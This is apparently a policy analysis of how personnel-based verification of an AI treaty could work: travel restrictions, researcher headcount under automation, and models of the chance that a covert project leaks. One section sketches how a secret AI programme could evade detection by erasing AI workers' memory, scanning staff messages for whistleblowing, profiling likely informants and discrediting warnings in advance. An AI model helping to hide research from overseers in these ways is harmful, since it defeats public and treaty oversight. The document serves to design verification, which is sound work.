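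Restrictions on relatives especially weaken offers of asylum. Scientists attending a conference abroad may be able to stay, but an offer of protection is worth much less to them if their children are at home and need permission to leave. The government can deter defection without threatening anyone. It can approve the scientist's trip, refuse the spouse's, and leave the scientist to imagine the consequences of defecting. A foreign state can promise the whole family visas, housing and money, but it cannot get them through the other country's border controls.

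Broad restrictions also make absences harder to interpret, much as commercial secrecy does with gaps in publication. Suppose a regular conference speaker misses 20 per cent of meetings if innocent and 90 per cent if working on a covert project, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the authorities block four out of five of the trips that researchers would otherwise make, whether or not they are on covert projects, the absence rates rise to 84 and 98 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

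Attendance would be as reassuring as before, but the verifier would see it only a fifth as often. In practice the government chooses who goes, and it could send a trusted member of a covert project because attendance looks innocent.

### Could the list show whom a state needs?

Travel restrictions arguably help a verifier instead. If officials do choose people by their importance to the country, the restriction list names the researchers a foreign agency would most like to find. Suppose that 25 of a country's 10,000 AI researchers work on a covert project and that all 25 are on a restriction list of 500. Someone picked at random from the 10,000 has a 1 in 400 chance of belonging to the project, while someone picked at random from the list has a 1 in 20 chance. The list would greatly narrow the agency's search, though the agency would still have to rule out 475 people.

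An agency using China's travel restrictions to monitor a treaty would first need the list of restricted researchers, which the Chinese government has not published. The agency might reconstruct part of it from declined invitations, passports held by employers and cancelled family holidays. Additions would probably be more useful than the list as a whole. Learning that an obscure engineer who had recently changed jobs suddenly needed permission for a family trip abroad would be much more informative than confirming that the founder of DeepSeek is on the list, as everyone expects.

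A government that foresaw this could restrict the obscure engineer and risk drawing attention to her, or let her travel and risk her talking to someone abroad. Restricting several thousand people would largely solve the problem by hiding the important names among many others. But the Straits Times notes that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff, so a government under commercial pressure might keep the list so short that it still reveals who is important. I expect an intelligence agency would learn something from such a list, but an international inspectorate with no spies of its own would learn very little.

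### When the know-how is in files

Automation would make it easier and less expensive for a government to confine its researchers. If AI systems did most of the research and only 20 people knew of the project in the earlier example, those people would make 40 trips a year between them, with a 33 per cent chance of at least one revealing conversation. Blocking four trips in five would cut that chance to 8 per cent. The government would also have far fewer families to watch and could afford to compensate them generously, and the restrictions would hardly affect commercial recruitment.

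However, confining people would do less to keep know-how in the country. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a scholar named Li on what happens when students and mid-career engineers become less mobile: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and contact, and written instructions do not fully convey it. To the extent that model weights come to hold this skill, someone could send it abroad as a file even if every researcher stayed home.

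China has also begun to control the files. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already released as open source would be exempt. The proposal was still a draft, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The commerce ministry's spokesperson cited the danger of misuse by malicious groups.

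Even if files held all the technical know-how, a covert project's staff would still know that the project existed. A manager who could not train a model unaided could tell a verifier which building to inspect. A government with a covert project would therefore still want to confine its staff, while one worried only about losing technology would have less reason to confine anybody. If governments then relaxed their general restrictions, any restrictions that remained would look more suspicious. But governments may not relax them. The Soviet authorities were still restricting Sakharov years after he had left weapons work, and a state with something to hide would benefit from keeping the rules broad.

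### A treaty right of contact

A treaty could leave national exit laws in place but make an exception for verification. The parties would agree on a register of researchers and managers whom the verifier may interview. A state would have to let anyone on the register travel to an agreed neutral country for an interview. It would also have to report any other exit ban on a registered person and give a reason. These reports would give the verifier some of what it could learn from a restriction list, without using a spy to get one.

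The treaty would also have to cover relatives and privacy, as the UN Security Council did in 2002 when it demanded that Iraq let inspectors interview people abroad, accompanied by their families and without Iraqi officials present. For AI researchers, it would need to forbid the kind of debriefing that China reportedly introduced in 2025, although a verifier could hardly detect one held in private. Choosing interviewees at random would help protect them, because an invitation would not mark anyone as an informant.

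Choosing interviewees by lot would work less well against an automated project, which would need fewer people. If the verifier interviewed a tenth of the register each year, its chance of meeting at least one member of a 20-person project would be about 88 per cent, but for a five-person project it would be only 41 per cent. Both figures assume that the members are in the register, and a state could leave little-known staff out of it. Meeting a member would not guarantee a disclosure either, because, as Harack and colleagues stress, the state could choose loyal people and threaten their families.

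Governments would resist giving inspectors a right to interview researchers privately abroad, for the same reasons they restrict travel now. A rival's intelligence service could use the interview to recruit the researcher, or a rival company could make a job offer. The right would presumably be reciprocal, so the United States would have to let inspectors, some of them perhaps Chinese, speak alone with Americans who hold security clearances. Governments would more easily accept interviews inside their own country, in a room the verifier controls, but the researcher would still be within reach of the local police.

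Some of these objections have partial answers. The host country could promise not to arrest interviewees, which would address the fear of another Meng case, and the parties could limit questions to agreed subjects. Companies could agree not to hire interviewees for several years. A state worried about defection would probably also demand that everyone return home after the interview. A verifier that accepted this demand could not offer asylum to an interviewee who disclosed a violation, and few people would disclose one if they had to go home afterward.

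## Researcher headcount and hiring as a measure of AI research

Counting researchers is meant to show how much research a country or company can do. If each researcher does a roughly known amount of work in a year, a laboratory with 50 of them can't be doing the work of 500, so a verifier can estimate the maximum amount of restricted research without reading any code. Hiring also shows where the effort is going. A company that claims to have stopped frontier research but keeps recruiting specialists in training large models would need to explain why. A list of researchers whose travel is restricted might also show which ones a government values most.

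Headcount and hiring figures are fairly easy to get. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that personnel departments already record staff by role, and that outsiders can gather some headcounts and hiring trends from public sources such as LinkedIn. But headcount sets a ceiling on research only while each researcher's output stays roughly constant, and AI systems are changing that.

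### How many people there are to count

Scher and colleagues' several estimates of the relevant population range from hundreds to tens of millions. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributor lists for six companies' models, then nearly doubled the total to allow for firms such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little detail. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be critical to frontier development. David Luan, who led an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model.

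Broader definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, but that includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, and there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers. Millions or tens of millions of people probably have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. One clue is that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025. In his later paper, Scher uses tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate.

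Whether counting is practical depends on which of these groups the verifier has to watch. If an analyst needed two days a year to confirm what one researcher was doing (an invented figure), 5,000 researchers would require about 45 analysts. Conference attendees would require about 640, and 10 million people with basic skills about 90,000. According to Scher, the manageable figure applies only if people rather than AI systems still drive the research. Otherwise the verifier might have to watch the millions of people with an ordinary technical education.

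### Following researchers in neighbouring fields

Article IX of the draft treaty would have each state assign an agency to stay in touch with researchers who work close to the forbidden subjects. The agency would tell them where the limits lie, penalise violations and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. An international body could also monitor the employment status of people who used to do restricted research or now work in adjacent areas. In another version of the text, published online as *Article IX*, the body could monitor their whereabouts as well.

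People in adjacent fields matter because a covert project could recruit them. For example, the draft permits research on medical diagnosis, and someone who trains diagnostic models has many of the skills a forbidden project would need. Employment records could show that such a person had resigned and never reappeared, or had joined a small company with no visible product, but they would not expose someone who kept a permitted job on paper while working on something else. The draft therefore also provides for interviews and embedded auditors.

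Scher and colleagues would consider extending the tracking to chip designers and chip makers, but suggest that watching companies would cost less than watching individuals. Firms in that industry depend on one another so heavily that a small group would have trouble making its own chips, whereas software research has no comparable barrier to small groups. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but concede that work on an alternative approach to machine intelligence might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

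Tracking researchers would probably work worst in the first year. The ban would make gaps in publication hard to interpret and send thousands of people looking for other work at once, so one more unexplained resignation would attract little attention. A government planning a covert project would have good reason to recruit then. The verifier would need a list of who worked where before the agreement took effect, and laboratories would have to supply it while they were still competing for the same staff.

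### A simple model of staff and automation

Suppose a project needs 500 researchers, and AI systems can take over a share f of their working hours while requiring negligible human time. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so the project needs 500 × (1 − f) people for the same output, as shown in the second column of the table. The third column assumes that a person spends six minutes checking each hour of work handed to AI systems.

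| Share of work automated (f) | Staff for the same output | Staff with supervision | Output if all 500 stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | 1× |
| 25% | 375 | 388 | 1.3× |
| 80% | 100 | 140 | 5× |
| 95% | 25 | 73 | 20× |

When f is high, small errors in it greatly change the estimated team size. A verifier who knew only that f was between 91 and 99 per cent would have to look for a team of anywhere from 45 people down to 5, not counting those needed for supervision.

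The last column shows what happens if an employer keeps everyone and does more research instead, assuming that only human time limits the work. A company with many rivals would probably choose this, at least in part, while a covert project would prefer the smaller staff. Headcount could therefore mislead a verifier at both kinds of organisation. With 80 per cent of the work automated, a declared laboratory that still employed 500 people could do research that used to take 2,500, and an upper estimate of its output based on the old productivity would be five times too low.

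A small team is also easier to hide among ordinary departures. Suppose an average of 400 researchers on a verifier's register drop out of sight each year for innocent reasons, such as retirement, illness or a change of career. If they do so independently, the yearly total will usually stay within about 40 of that average. A government that took 500 people from the register in one year would more than double the total. Taking 100 would still stand out, but taking 25 would look like normal variation.

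The model leaves out several things that would keep staff numbers up. At six minutes of supervision an hour, the project would need 50 people even if AI systems did all the original work. But the six minutes is a guess, and a government in a hurry could check less and accept more mistakes. Automation also creates new work, such as reading the logs that AI agents leave.

Human labour may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because AI systems make each remaining person more productive. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that headcount could stay high or rise as long as the research still needs people for something, such as setting its direction. Headcount might not fall until the change that the verifier cares about is nearly complete. Funding cycles, the labour market and changes of strategy can also raise or lower headcount without any change in automation.

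The model also assumes that the project has all the chips it needs, both to run its AI systems and to carry out their experiments. That assumption is doubtful and is discussed separately below.

### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into the company's production codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025.

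Neither figure can be used as the value of f. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research, and engineering includes setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as well as writing code. If staff used to spend 40 per cent of their time writing code (again an invented figure) and Claude took over 80 per cent of that, f would be 32 per cent, and a team of 500 would still need 340 people.

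Even 340 is too low if people have to check what Claude writes. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so supervision there evidently takes more than negligible time. Eight times as much code also does not mean eight times as much research, because code that takes almost no effort to write may include tests and minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

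Google reported early in 2026 that AI systems generated half of its new code, but this figure has the same limitation. Evidence about choosing what to investigate would be more useful to a verifier, because that is the work people are most likely to keep doing. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is much easier than running a research programme, which also requires producing the ideas and deciding when to abandon them.

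Standard tests also show rapid improvement. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which was about as much as METR could measure with the tasks it had.

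These results strongly suggest that AI systems can handle more than small fragments of research, but they are a poor guide to how many people a project needs. Most of the tests cover software engineering, with a clear goal and a way of marking the answer, whereas a real project has vague objectives, takes months and involves coordinating many people. A project might still depend on a few people for the remaining work even if an AI system passed every test.

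In one Anthropic scenario, summarised by The Decoder, people keep control of the direction of research while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the simple model, those ratios correspond to an f of 99 or 99.9 per cent. A project that once needed 500 people would need five at the lower figure and one person working part-time at the higher. Anthropic believes it is heading towards this scenario, but the share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how close it has got.

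The figures also come from Anthropic and concern its own product. Fortune notes that the company was preparing to go public at the same time as it urged an industry-wide pause, and impressive figures would help with both. Under an agreement the incentive could reverse, since a laboratory might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A verifier comparing figures from before and after an agreement could then mistake a change in reporting for a slowdown in automation.

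### Why chips matter more when people matter less

If AI systems can replace most of a research staff, a project's capacity depends increasingly on how many chips it has, because chips run both the experiments and the AI systems that do the research. How much this constrains a small covert project depends on how much compute new ideas require. The two main studies of that question seem at first to conflict.

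Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s. He catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the total computation in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed on a single machine with eight much older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

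Total computation grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount of it, and hardware capacity roughly doubled each year. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and those with significant computation would typically need 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues' draft would let anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring, and they calculate that these would take two years to perform that many operations, under optimistic assumptions about efficiency. But the trends come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of chips, and researchers with few chips would presumably find ways to use less computation.

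Barnett also counts only the experiments in successful papers. He leaves out the failed attempts that came before them and often the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. His figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they could have succeeded with less.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such innovations improve training efficiency. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. At small scale, all the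 improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending that trend to 2023 training budgets gives an early kind of Transformer an advantage of about 350 times. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make valuable methods harder to discover as well as harder to benefit from. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the 350 is a long extrapolation and is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend.

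The findings are compatible. For example, the Transformer's inventors needed very little hardware, but most of its value appeared when others trained much larger models. But Barnett thinks that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think they may slow it substantially. Neither study settles this question for current systems, because both mostly leave out the later stages of training, where developers have also made large gains.

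The two results together suggest that a covert project with a dozen staff and a few unmonitored chips would have AI agents that could propose far more methods than it could test properly. Better judgement about what to test would help, and AI systems may develop it. But the project would eventually have to use a large cluster, which a verifier is much more likely to find than a dozen people.

### Could a verifier measure automation directly?

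Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, several of which might make up for the weakness of headcount. One is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI systems replace salaried staff. Companies' budget and tax records already contain most of the data needed to calculate it.

However, the capital share could rise for reasons other than automation. A laboratory that pays 500 researchers $1 million each and spends $1.5 billion on compute for research has a capital share of 75 per cent, ignoring other costs. If automation let it cut the staff to 100, the share would rise to 94 per cent. The share would rise by the same amount if the laboratory kept all 500 researchers and spent $7.5 billion on compute for bigger training runs. The measure also becomes less sensitive as the staff shrinks, which is when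 a verifier would need it most. With compute spending still at $1.5 billion, cutting the staff from 100 to 25 would raise the share only from 94 to 98 per cent.

How researchers spend their time is closer to what the verifier wants to know. Under this proposal, software would watch researchers' screens and sort their work into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing the output of AI systems. If people moved from doing the research to directing and checking AI systems, that would be strong evidence of automation, and the measured checking time would replace the model's guess of six minutes. The software couldn't record someone thinking about a problem on the way home, and a change in company priorities could also shift the figures.

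A verifier could get such records only inside a declared organisation. Scher separately lists employee-monitoring software overseen by inspectors as a possible mechanism, so one installation might serve both purposes. Staff would have good reason to object. In a country that already restricts its researchers' travel, the security service could also use a minute-by-minute record of their work.

How a company divides its compute may be the most promising measure, because a verifier could check it without relying entirely on the company. If more compute goes to internal AI agents while the amount used to serve customers stays the same, automation is probably increasing. Companies consider this information highly sensitive, and many stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. But under the draft treaty, inspectors would already be monitoring large data centres, partly to distinguish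 the training of new models from the use of existing ones. To tell whether a running model was answering a customer or designing an experiment, they might also need software that classifies the content of the work, which companies would resist even more strongly.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that figures companies collect about themselves may be difficult to verify, and suggest that independent organisations corroborate them. For governments, they recommend confidential reporting systems, perhaps with industry-wide totals. Such totals could help a government follow a trend, but they would be of little use to a treaty partner, who needs to know what each laboratory is doing.

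Most of these measures also record automation after it has happened. AI systems might do nearly all of a laboratory's research while one human task, such as choosing the direction, limits the pace. Automating that task could speed up the research dramatically but hardly change the capital share or the hours people work.

A covert project would not report any of these figures, but a verifier could use measurements at declared laboratories to estimate roughly how small such a project might be. If the share of automated work there rose from 25 to 80 per cent, the verifier should look for teams of 100 instead of 375. A register from which nobody was apparently missing would then be much weaker evidence that no covert project existed. The estimate could be too high if a government had secretly trained or stolen a more capable model than the declared laboratories had, because it could then manage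 with fewer people.

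## Programme size and the chance that a secret leaks

One member who talks can expose a team too small to show up in employment records. A simple formula gives the chance of a leak from the number of people who know the secret, how long they have to keep it and how likely each of them is to reveal it. Nobody has measured that individual likelihood for secret AI research, and a widely publicised estimate for secrets in general comes from three American scandals.

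### The basic model

Let λ, the leak rate, be the chance per person per year that someone who knows of a secret project reveals it to the verifier. If λ is small and constant, the chance that one person keeps quiet for T years is e^(−λT). If N people know and each acts independently, the chance that they all keep quiet is that number multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−λNT). The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore:

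1 − e^(−λNT)

N and T affect the chance of a leak only through their product, the total person-years of keeping the secret. Ten people who keep it for six years create the same risk as sixty who keep it for one.

Each additional person raises the chance of a disclosure by less than the one before. If λNT is 5, the chance is over 99 per cent, and halving the staff lowers it only to 92 per cent. If λNT is 0.2, the chance is 18 per cent, and halving the staff nearly halves it. A verifier therefore loses little when a large, leak-prone project first cuts staff, and much more when an already small project cuts further.

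### A leak rate from three scandals

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tests claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. It estimates a realistic leak rate from three secrets that individual insiders exposed. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. In the 1990s, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI.

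| Case | People Grimes assumed knew | Years until exposure | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each secret came out. In the basic model, this makes λ at least 0.69 divided by the number of person-years. PRISM had 180,000 person-years on his figures, which gives a rate of about 3.9 in a million, or 4.09 in a million with his slightly different formula. He used this rate, the lowest he found, to test the conspiracy theories so that the supposed conspirators would have the best chance of keeping their secrets. Even so, he found that a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 per cent chance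 of exposure within 3.7 years.

His formula differs because he calculated the chance of at least one leak in a year and then used it as the average number of leaks per year. The two are almost equal when leaks are rare. But a probability cannot exceed one, so the average in his formula can never exceed one leak a year. For the moon landing, the basic model reaches a 95 per cent chance of a leak in 1.8 years, about half the time his formula gives. For a group of a few hundred at his rate, the difference is negligible.

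The paper also contained a mathematical error. Its graphs showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because a leaked secret stays leaked. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, ran a simple simulation and found that the formula treated a shrinking group as if it had always been its current size. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time. His main conclusions did not change, nor did his other results for groups of constant size.

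The data are a bigger problem than the error. Robbins calls the headcounts guesswork, and points out that 30,000 was the NSA's entire workforce, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about PRISM. Grimes chose high headcounts on purpose, to keep his estimate of the leak rate low, but this choice greatly affects the result. For a secret shared by 287 people, the basic model puts the chance of a leak within three years at 0.3 per cent if 30,000 people knew about PRISM, 28 per cent if 300 did, and 96 per cent if 30 did.

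Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the sample includes only secrets that came out. Including those that are still secret would lower the leak rate, but nobody can count them. He also argues that the Tuskegee deception began in 1932, whereas Grimes counted from the 1940s, when penicillin became an effective treatment. Counting 40 years instead of 25 would reduce the leak rate for Tuskegee to about 2.6 in a million. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases could bias the rate upwards but thinks his inflated headcounts lower it by more. He may be right, but the size of both errors is unknown.

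The three whistleblowers also had no foreign verifier offering money and asylum for the information. At best, the rates describe how often people expose wrongdoing on their own initiative, mostly bearing the consequences themselves. A treaty could raise the rates by offering these incentives.

### From 287 people to 20

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, and these counts can stand in for the number of people who would know about a conventional project. The table gives the chance of at least one disclosure in three years for teams of those sizes and for two much smaller ones. The last column uses an illustrative rate of 1 per cent of those who know coming forward each year, which active recruitment and rewards might produce.

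| People who know | 4.09 in a million (PRISM) | 245 in a million (FBI) | 1 per cent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,254 (Gemini) | 1.5% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 529 (Llama 3) | 0.6% | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 0.35% | 19% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 0.4% | 14% |

Even a large programme can stay secret. At the PRISM rate, a government could run a project the size of Gemini for three years and almost certainly keep it secret. By Grimes's calculation, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with at most a 5 per cent chance of failure. The common belief that hundreds of people cannot keep a secret is therefore true only if the leak rate is far above his lowest estimate. If the rate is that low, the verifier loses almost nothing when research is automated, because human sources would rarely have revealed anything anyway.

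At a leak rate of 1 per cent, using automation to cut the team from 287 to 20 lowers the chance of a disclosure from near certainty to 45 per cent. If AI systems also shorten the work from three years to one, the total falls from 861 person-years to 20, and the chance drops to 18 per cent. For the verifier to have an even chance of hearing from someone, the leak rate would need to be 0.08 per cent in the original project and 3.5 per cent in the automated one.

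A shorter project also leaves less time to respond. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so a disclosure can come too late to matter. Suppose that a verifier needs six months to confirm a report and get governments to act. At the 1 per cent rate, the chance that someone in a 20-person project discloses it in time is 39 per cent if the project lasts three years, about 10 per cent if it lasts one year, and zero if it lasts six months.

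A government would gain much less by automating a covert project that had already started. If 287 people knew about it and 267 left, the 267 would still know, and some might resent losing their jobs. Grimes considered the case of a group that gets rid of conspirators, and thought that removing them rapidly would cause panic and disunity, making the survivors more likely to talk. The safest project for a violator would be small from the beginning. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, concludes on philosophical grounds that no version of the "someone would have talked" argument can rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Conventional AI projects need new members as they grow, but an automated one could add copies of an AI system instead.

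### Loyalty, access and proof

The calculations assume that people leak independently. But colleagues live under the same government, face the same threats and may share the same beliefs about the project, so either several of them are willing to talk or none is. Suppose that in half of all covert projects nobody would ever talk, while in the other half the leak rate is 2 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a disclosure from 287 people over three years falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50, and from 20 people it falls from 45 per cent to 35. Shared loyalty therefore lowers the chance of disclosure most for large teams, where the basic model gives the most confidence. Automation also reduces that chance by less than the basic model implies, because it was lower to begin with.

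Members of a project also do not all know the same things. Hagen quotes another critic of Grimes, the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who notes that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. A government can divide a project into compartments, so that an engineer who speeds up a training program never learns whose model it will train. If only 40 of 287 staff understood that their work broke the treaty, the chance of a disclosure over three years at the 1 per cent rate would be 70 per cent. Replacing the other 247 with AI systems would not change that figure, but cutting the 40 to 20 would reduce it to 45 per cent.

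This weakens the case that automation will ruin personnel-based monitoring, since compartments may already have caused much of the harm. However, people outside the inner circle can still stumble on a secret. Dentith argues that the whistleblowers in Grimes's three cases were not conspirators. Whitehurst reported fraud he had taken no part in, and Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee experiment through his job at the Public Health Service. N should therefore include everyone in a position to find out, a group that is harder to count than the staff or the conspirators. An automated project would have fewer such bystanders.

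A violator that needs fewer people could also vet them better, which would lower the leak rate. If the 20 most loyal members of a team have a leak rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the illustrative average, the chance of a disclosure over three years is about 6 per cent instead of 45. This is probably the objection to the basic model that matters most for automated projects, because being able to choose loyal people would help a violator more than having fewer of them.

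A disclosure must also convince someone. Grimes assumes that any leak from a conspirator ends the conspiracy, but Hagen shows that this is wrong even for PRISM. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said publicly in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. NSA employees Thomas Drake and William Binney also tried to raise the alarm, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. The useful leak rate is therefore the rate at which people come forward multiplied by the chance that the verifier believes them. If the verifier believes only one report in four, a 1 per cent rate falls to 0.25 per cent, and the chance of a convincing disclosure from 20 people over three years falls from 45 to 14 per cent.

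A treaty verifier should be easier to convince than the general public. It can question a source in private, compare the account with other intelligence and ask to see a particular building, without needing to persuade a newspaper first.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War employed well over 100,000 people. If 100,000 of them had known the secret for three years, Grimes's lowest rate would give a 71 per cent chance of public exposure. Yet the American public learned of the bomb only in August 1945, when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. Most workers did not know what they were helping to make. If only 1,000 people had known, the same calculation would give a 1.2 per cent chance.

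The Soviet Union was much better informed. Historians have identified at least three people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, who passed secrets to Soviet intelligence: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. A project can therefore stay hidden from its own public while a rival government reads its technical reports. Ross counts a conspiracy as exposed only when a reputable news source has affirmed that it exists, and by that standard the Manhattan Project succeeded in staying secret. A treaty verifier would care more about leaks to a rival government, because its own government needs to know about a violation whether or not the press reports it.

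Penetration by a rival can also be much more common than public whistleblowing. If roughly 5,000 people worked at Los Alamos for two years (an illustrative figure), the three Soviet sources there amount to 300 per million person-years, about 70 times Grimes's lowest estimate. At that rate, a rival would have a 23 per cent chance of acquiring a source in a 287-person project over three years, but only about a 2 per cent chance in a 20-person project. However, these sources had unusual motives. Fuchs and Hall acted largely from conviction, when the Soviet Union was a US ally and had many foreign sympathisers. A foreign service recruiting AI researchers might have to depend more on money or fear.

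Intelligence officers also choose whom to approach, which the basic model ignores. Suppose that a foreign service can make 20 careful approaches a year and that one in twenty succeeds. It can then expect an average of one recruit a year, and has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one within three years, whether the team has 287 people or 20. On these assumptions, shrinking the project to 20 people does not protect it. But the service would have to know who the 20 were, approach all of them each year and hope that nobody who refused told the authorities. A larger team gives it more chances to find someone discontented, and more people to try after a refusal.

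*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a journal of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical collection cheap, fills the information environment with noise and possibly undermines the security of electronic communications. It also warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. Human sources could thus become both more valuable and harder to run, so the leak rate could rise or fall.

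A spy's information is also harder to use openly than a whistleblower's. Fuchs did not confess until 1950, and the public learned of Hall's role only in the 1990s. A government with a source inside a covert AI project might keep quiet about a violation to protect that source, and its treaty partners would go on believing that no one had broken the treaty.

### Would AI workers keep secrets better?

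AI systems reduce the number of people a programme needs, and they might also keep secrets better than the people they replace. This argument is usually made about an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do most AI research and rapidly build more capable successors. It applies both to a company hiding such a period from the public and its own government and to a state hiding one from a treaty partner.

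Strict secrecy makes research harder when people do the work. A ruthless government could shut its researchers in a compound for years, question them regularly with lie detectors, record every conversation and feed them false news about the rest of the project. But the researchers would work less well, and many would refuse to join. An AI system doesn't go home after work, and its operators can record everything it writes, question it repeatedly and erase its memory at the end of a task. These precautions take little effort, and a company could apply them to thousands of AI workers at once.

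The same company could use AI systems to control what its human staff find out. It might move most of its researchers to ordinary products without dismissing anyone, so outsiders would see no sudden departures. A few trusted people would direct the AI workers. Software would search internal messages for signs of whistleblowing and profile employees to keep likely informants away from sensitive work. AI assistants could release each piece of information only to people who needed it, which would make strict compartmentalisation less of a burden.

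There are good reasons to doubt this. Large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Investors want customers and revenue, which a company would sacrifice by keeping its best models to itself. The company may also need feedback from customers to train those models. Foreign intelligence services would watch any leading company closely. Employees might resist such a reorganisation, and large companies are slow to change direction.

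A secret AI research programme might still go undetected. From outside, a data centre that runs research agents looks similar to one that serves customers, and it may have been built long before the secret work begins. A company could pay for the work by selling older models, or a government could finance it. If the decisive period lasted only a few months, foreign intelligence services would have little time to notice. An employee who spoke out might sound like one more person exaggerating the abilities of AI, unless they brought research logs or internal correspondence. A company could also make genuine warnings less credible by spreading false ones in advance.

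The argument is stronger for AI workers than for the people who direct them. Replacing 267 researchers with well-controlled software removes 267 potential informants, but the remaining 20 people still know what the project is for. Each may also have wider access, since someone who supervises thousands of AI workers needs to see what they produce. Snowden's case suggests that one person with documents can matter more than several without them. A fully secret intelligence explosion therefore seems possible but not especially likely. A state with a strong security service would find it easier to arrange than a company whose staff can resign and talk to journalists.

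### How a shortage of chips could prolong the secret

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed recent attempt to work out how a treaty could cope with covert projects. It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the plan starts from chips, claiming that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing capacity sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects.

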